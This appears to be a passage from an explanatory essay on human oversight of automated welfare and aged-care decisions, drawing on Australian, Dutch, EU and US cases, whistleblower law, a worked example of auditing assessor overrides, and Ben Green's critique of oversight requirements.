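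The Commonwealth Ombudsman independently investigated the Australian software that kept cancelling job seekers' payments after the law had given officials discretion. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examines why the department that developed the legal change had not put it into practice. Understanding why could help prevent similar failures, whereas repaying the job seekers could not. The agencies accepted the recommendations, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025), which also calls for ongoing testing of automated decisions.

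The investigation came late, however. The department did not pause one type of cancellation, which had affected 45 job seekers, until September 2024, a year after outside lawyers noticed the fault. An agency can often pause an automatic penalty as soon as it has serious doubts, because it can impose the penalty later if the doubts prove unfounded. It can't pause home care in the same way, but it could keep a client's previous hours until someone has checked the new result.

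A single complaint can also lead to an independent investigation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) resulted from the case of "Mr D" and urges agencies to be willing to check automated decisions.

In June 2026, Australia gave everyone with motor neurone disease priority access to home care. Unlike correcting individual forms, this rule change also helped people who had never complained. The government could check whether it worked by comparing how long people with the disease waited before and after the change.

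Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is reassessing Carer's Allowance debts going back to 2015. Rechecking past cases can be quick when the fault is in the code, because the agency can run the corrected software on the answers it has stored. Rechecking is much harder when the form never asked for the missing fact. For example, searching the coded answers would not find other clients whose husbands were about to have heart surgery, so the department would have to search the free-text notes or contact people.

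Telling workers what happened to their reports is probably the step that requires the fewest resources. NASA sends a dated receipt to people who report an incident and publishes a monthly newsletter about what it has learned from reports. In the American county, the lack of any follow-up was one of the main complaints. An agency that does not follow up may receive fewer reports later.

### How the Netherlands passes problems up from the service desk

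When staff in the Dutch childcare benefits affair saw a family lose its whole allowance over a small shortfall, they had no clerical mistake to correct, so somebody needed to tell the people who could change the law.

In February 2021 a Dutch parliamentary committee published *Klem tussen balie en beleid* (roughly, "Caught between the service desk and policy"). The report criticised ministers and parliament for paying too little attention to how laws work in practice. Dutch agencies now regularly publish a *stand van de uitvoering* ("state of implementation"), a report describing the rules that cause trouble for their staff and clients. The government also introduced a check on how new laws are working for citizens and agencies about a year after they take effect.

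The Dutch child benefit agency uses a method called *Garage de Bedoeling* ("Garage of the Intention"). Staff bring in a case where the rules produce a result the law was hardly meant to have, and colleagues from different fields look for a lawful solution. The client gets help without waiting for parliament to change the law. If similar cases keep coming in, the agency can take them to the ministry as evidence of a problem with the rule.

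These reforms make it harder for a minister to claim that nobody knew about a problem, but they don't oblige anyone to solve it. Counting how many problems in one year's reports appear again in the next would help show whether they are being solved. Each agency also writes its own report, so it is more likely to describe a bad law than its own misconduct. The tax authority might well have reported the all-or-nothing rule for childcare allowances, but it seems much less likely to have reported that its risk model used nationality.

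### What whistleblower laws protect

Workers may need legal protection when they report a fault their agency would rather not discuss. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires an organisation to acknowledge a report within seven days and give the worker feedback within three months. If the worker is later dismissed or demoted and challenges the decision, the employer must prove it had another reason. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of it.

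In Australia, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 protects federal public servants and many employees of federal contractors who report illegal conduct or maladministration, but it does not cover a mere disagreement with government policy. An assessor who reports that the IAT gives a lower level than the Aged Care Rules prescribe is alleging that the software breaks the law. But if she reports that the Rules themselves give too little weight to dementia, the department could call this a disagreement with policy, even though her clients lose just as much care. Colleen Taylor's complaint about Robodebt was easier to classify because she said that staff were raising debts that did not exist.

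A ban on reprisals does not ensure that anyone reads a report, so the European deadline for feedback may help more than the ban in an agency where staff are mainly discouraged rather than afraid. But an organisation could meet the deadline by replying only that it has noted the concern.

### What the European and American rules require

The AI Act would make some of these steps compulsory in the EU. It treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who can get essential benefits and services, or to reduce or reclaim them. The developer must design such a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and override its output. (The Act calls the developer the "provider", which has nothing to do with home-care providers.)

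An agency that uses the system is a "deployer" under the Act and must assign oversight to people with the training, competence and authority to do it. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the developer and the regulator and stop using the system. An Australian delegate who could only confirm the assessor's answers would hardly have the authority the Act requires.

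The developer must report a serious incident to the regulator, normally within 15 days of learning about it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A care budget set one level too low may not qualify, even if the same fault affects thousands of people. An agency that collected only reports of serious incidents would miss many of the errors that assessors and carers notice.

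Most of this has not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The AI Act also does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Dividing a person's annual earnings by 26 would almost certainly not count as AI, so a scheme like Robodebt in the EU could escape these duties entirely. The IAT would be harder to classify because it combines written criteria with regression equations. Australia's health department insists on calling it an algorithm, a distinction that would matter more under EU law than it does in Australia.

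Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and covers simple software too. It restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing and in many cases gives people the right to have a human step in. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The restriction may therefore still apply when an agency has an official approve whatever the software produces.

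In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to important services. Federal agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them, train their operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They must also seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although senior officials can grant waivers.

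This list is fairly close to what the workers in the housing study wanted. But the memorandum binds federal agencies, so it doesn't apply directly to a county that ranks people for housing or a state that calculates hours of home care. It is also an executive instruction, so a later administration can replace it without Congress's approval.

### The Australian bill to restore the override

The most direct attempt to give workers back their authority is the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. The Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) says the Senate passed it on 2 July, with the Greens, the conservative Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock as co-sponsors. To become law, it must also pass the House of Representatives, where the Labor government has a majority. Head Topics reports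 that in late November a Senate committee was still asking for the law to allow overrides, so the bill had not taken effect by then.

According to documents quoted by Egan, the bill would limit the IAT to "a supporting capacity only" and let the assessor record an outcome based on professional judgement. Liao writes that it would also require decision notices to explain how the agency used the tool, and let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a reassessment if they think the algorithm was wrong.

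The right to a reassessment would help only people who ask for one. The explanation in the notice might prompt more people to ask, but the department would still have to look for similar cases itself.

Accounts differ on which results assessors could override. Liao writes that assessors could change a result they judged to be wrong, whereas Aged Care Insite says they could do so if the tool had "under‑identified" a person's needs or priority. If assessors could only raise a level, nearly every override would increase spending, and the department could reasonably complain that the log contained no evidence of levels that were too high.

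The government prefers its own route for exceptional cases, due to open in January 2027. According to Egan, the opposition argues that only legislation can guarantee human review. This argument has some weight, since official guidance in May 2025 described an override that assessors no longer had by November. A statutory power would be harder to remove unnoticed. But a government can adjust its own procedure in weeks if the first version works badly, while it would need Parliament to amend a badly drafted law.

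### Would overrides bring back unequal treatment?

The government removed the override because assessors in different places had made very different decisions. That concern is legitimate, because if overrides depend on the assessor, clients with a bold assessor will do better than clients with a timid one.

One reply is to allow overrides but require a specific reason and have independent clinicians check a sample. They should check accepted results as well as overrides, without knowing which is which. Suppose assessors override 500 of 10,000 results. Clinicians check 100 of the overrides and find 70 justified. They also check 300 of the 9,500 accepted results and find nine wrong, or 3 percent. If the samples are typical, and every justified override leads to the right level, the totals would look like this:

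| | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Wrong results that assessors corrected | 350 |
| Correct results that assessors made wrong | 150 |
| Wrong results that assessors accepted | 285 |
| Wrong results without any overrides | 635 |
| Wrong results with overrides | 435 |

In this example, overrides remove 200 errors. If only 30 of the 100 sampled overrides had been justified, assessors would have corrected 150 results and made 350 correct ones wrong, and clients as a group would have been better off without overrides. If the errors are equally serious, overrides reduce harm overall only when more than half of them are justified. An agency could use this test to decide whether to keep the override power, limit it to certain cases or train particular assessors.

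The sample can also reveal unequal treatment. If clinicians agree with 80 percent of the overrides at one organisation and 40 percent at another, the second probably needs closer supervision. The agency could require a colleague's approval for overrides there without taking the power to override away from everyone else.

The agency can also use recurring overrides to improve a rule. If assessors keep changing levels because a carer is about to have an operation, and the clinicians agree with them, the designers could add a question about whether the carer will be able to continue over the next six months. Mrs Hale would then get the right level even if her assessor was unwilling to argue for it. Overrides create some inconsistency while they last, but designers can use them to find the rule that treats people in different situations the same way.

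This reply works only if somebody pays for the checking and the designers act on what it finds. A government that restored the override without doing either could end up with both old problems: a flawed rule and assessors who depart from it in different ways.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, is sceptical of overrides for a different reason. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examines 41 policy documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms and argues that nearly all of them assume, without good evidence, that people can recognise an algorithm's mistakes. Some of the documents restrict decisions made without any human involvement. Others call for a person to keep discretion over the decision, or require that person's contribution to be "meaningful".

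Most research, he writes, suggests that people can't do this reliably. If so, requiring human oversight fails to protect the public and also makes a bad algorithm seem acceptable, because the agency can point to the official who has the final say. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame that official.

This could easily happen in Australia if the bill became law. An assessor with 20 visits that week might not have time to justify Level 5 for Mrs Hale and so accept Level 3. At present the department has to answer for the level, since nobody else can change it. If assessors could override the level, the department could say that a qualified assessor had reviewed the result and agreed. In the sampled example, 285 clients would still have the wrong level, and an assessor's name would be on each of their forms.

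The evidence from Allegheny County fits part of Green's argument. The call screeners there made up for many scores that were too low, so people can help. But the county would have been wrong to treat their presence as proof that the scores were sound.

Green wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions, with evidence that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could not start using the algorithm without democratic approval. He argues that if an algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, the agency shouldn't use it at all, whoever has the final say. He doesn't want governments to drop human oversight and let algorithms decide alone.

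Under such a rule, Australia's department would have had to show before November 2025 how often the IAT gave the right level, and whether assessors improved or worsened the results when they could change them. Its trials had established neither. Supporters of the override would also need evidence that assessors can use it well. Their best current argument is that a worker who can see a mistake shouldn't have to leave it in place. That is a strong argument for helping one client, but it doesn't show that overrides would reduce errors overall.

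To prevent blame from shifting, the agency could decide in advance who is responsible for which errors. An assessor who enters a false answer is responsible for it. If truthful answers lead to the wrong level, the designers should be responsible for the rule, even if the assessor could have overridden it and didn't. The agency would then treat overrides as help in finding faults.

Approval before launch can't replace reports from workers, because a system can become less accurate after it has passed every test. The housing algorithm stayed the same while the county began reaching homeless people who had never phoned for help. A review board could have had good reason to approve the original version and still not have known about this change, but outreach workers were meeting those people every day.
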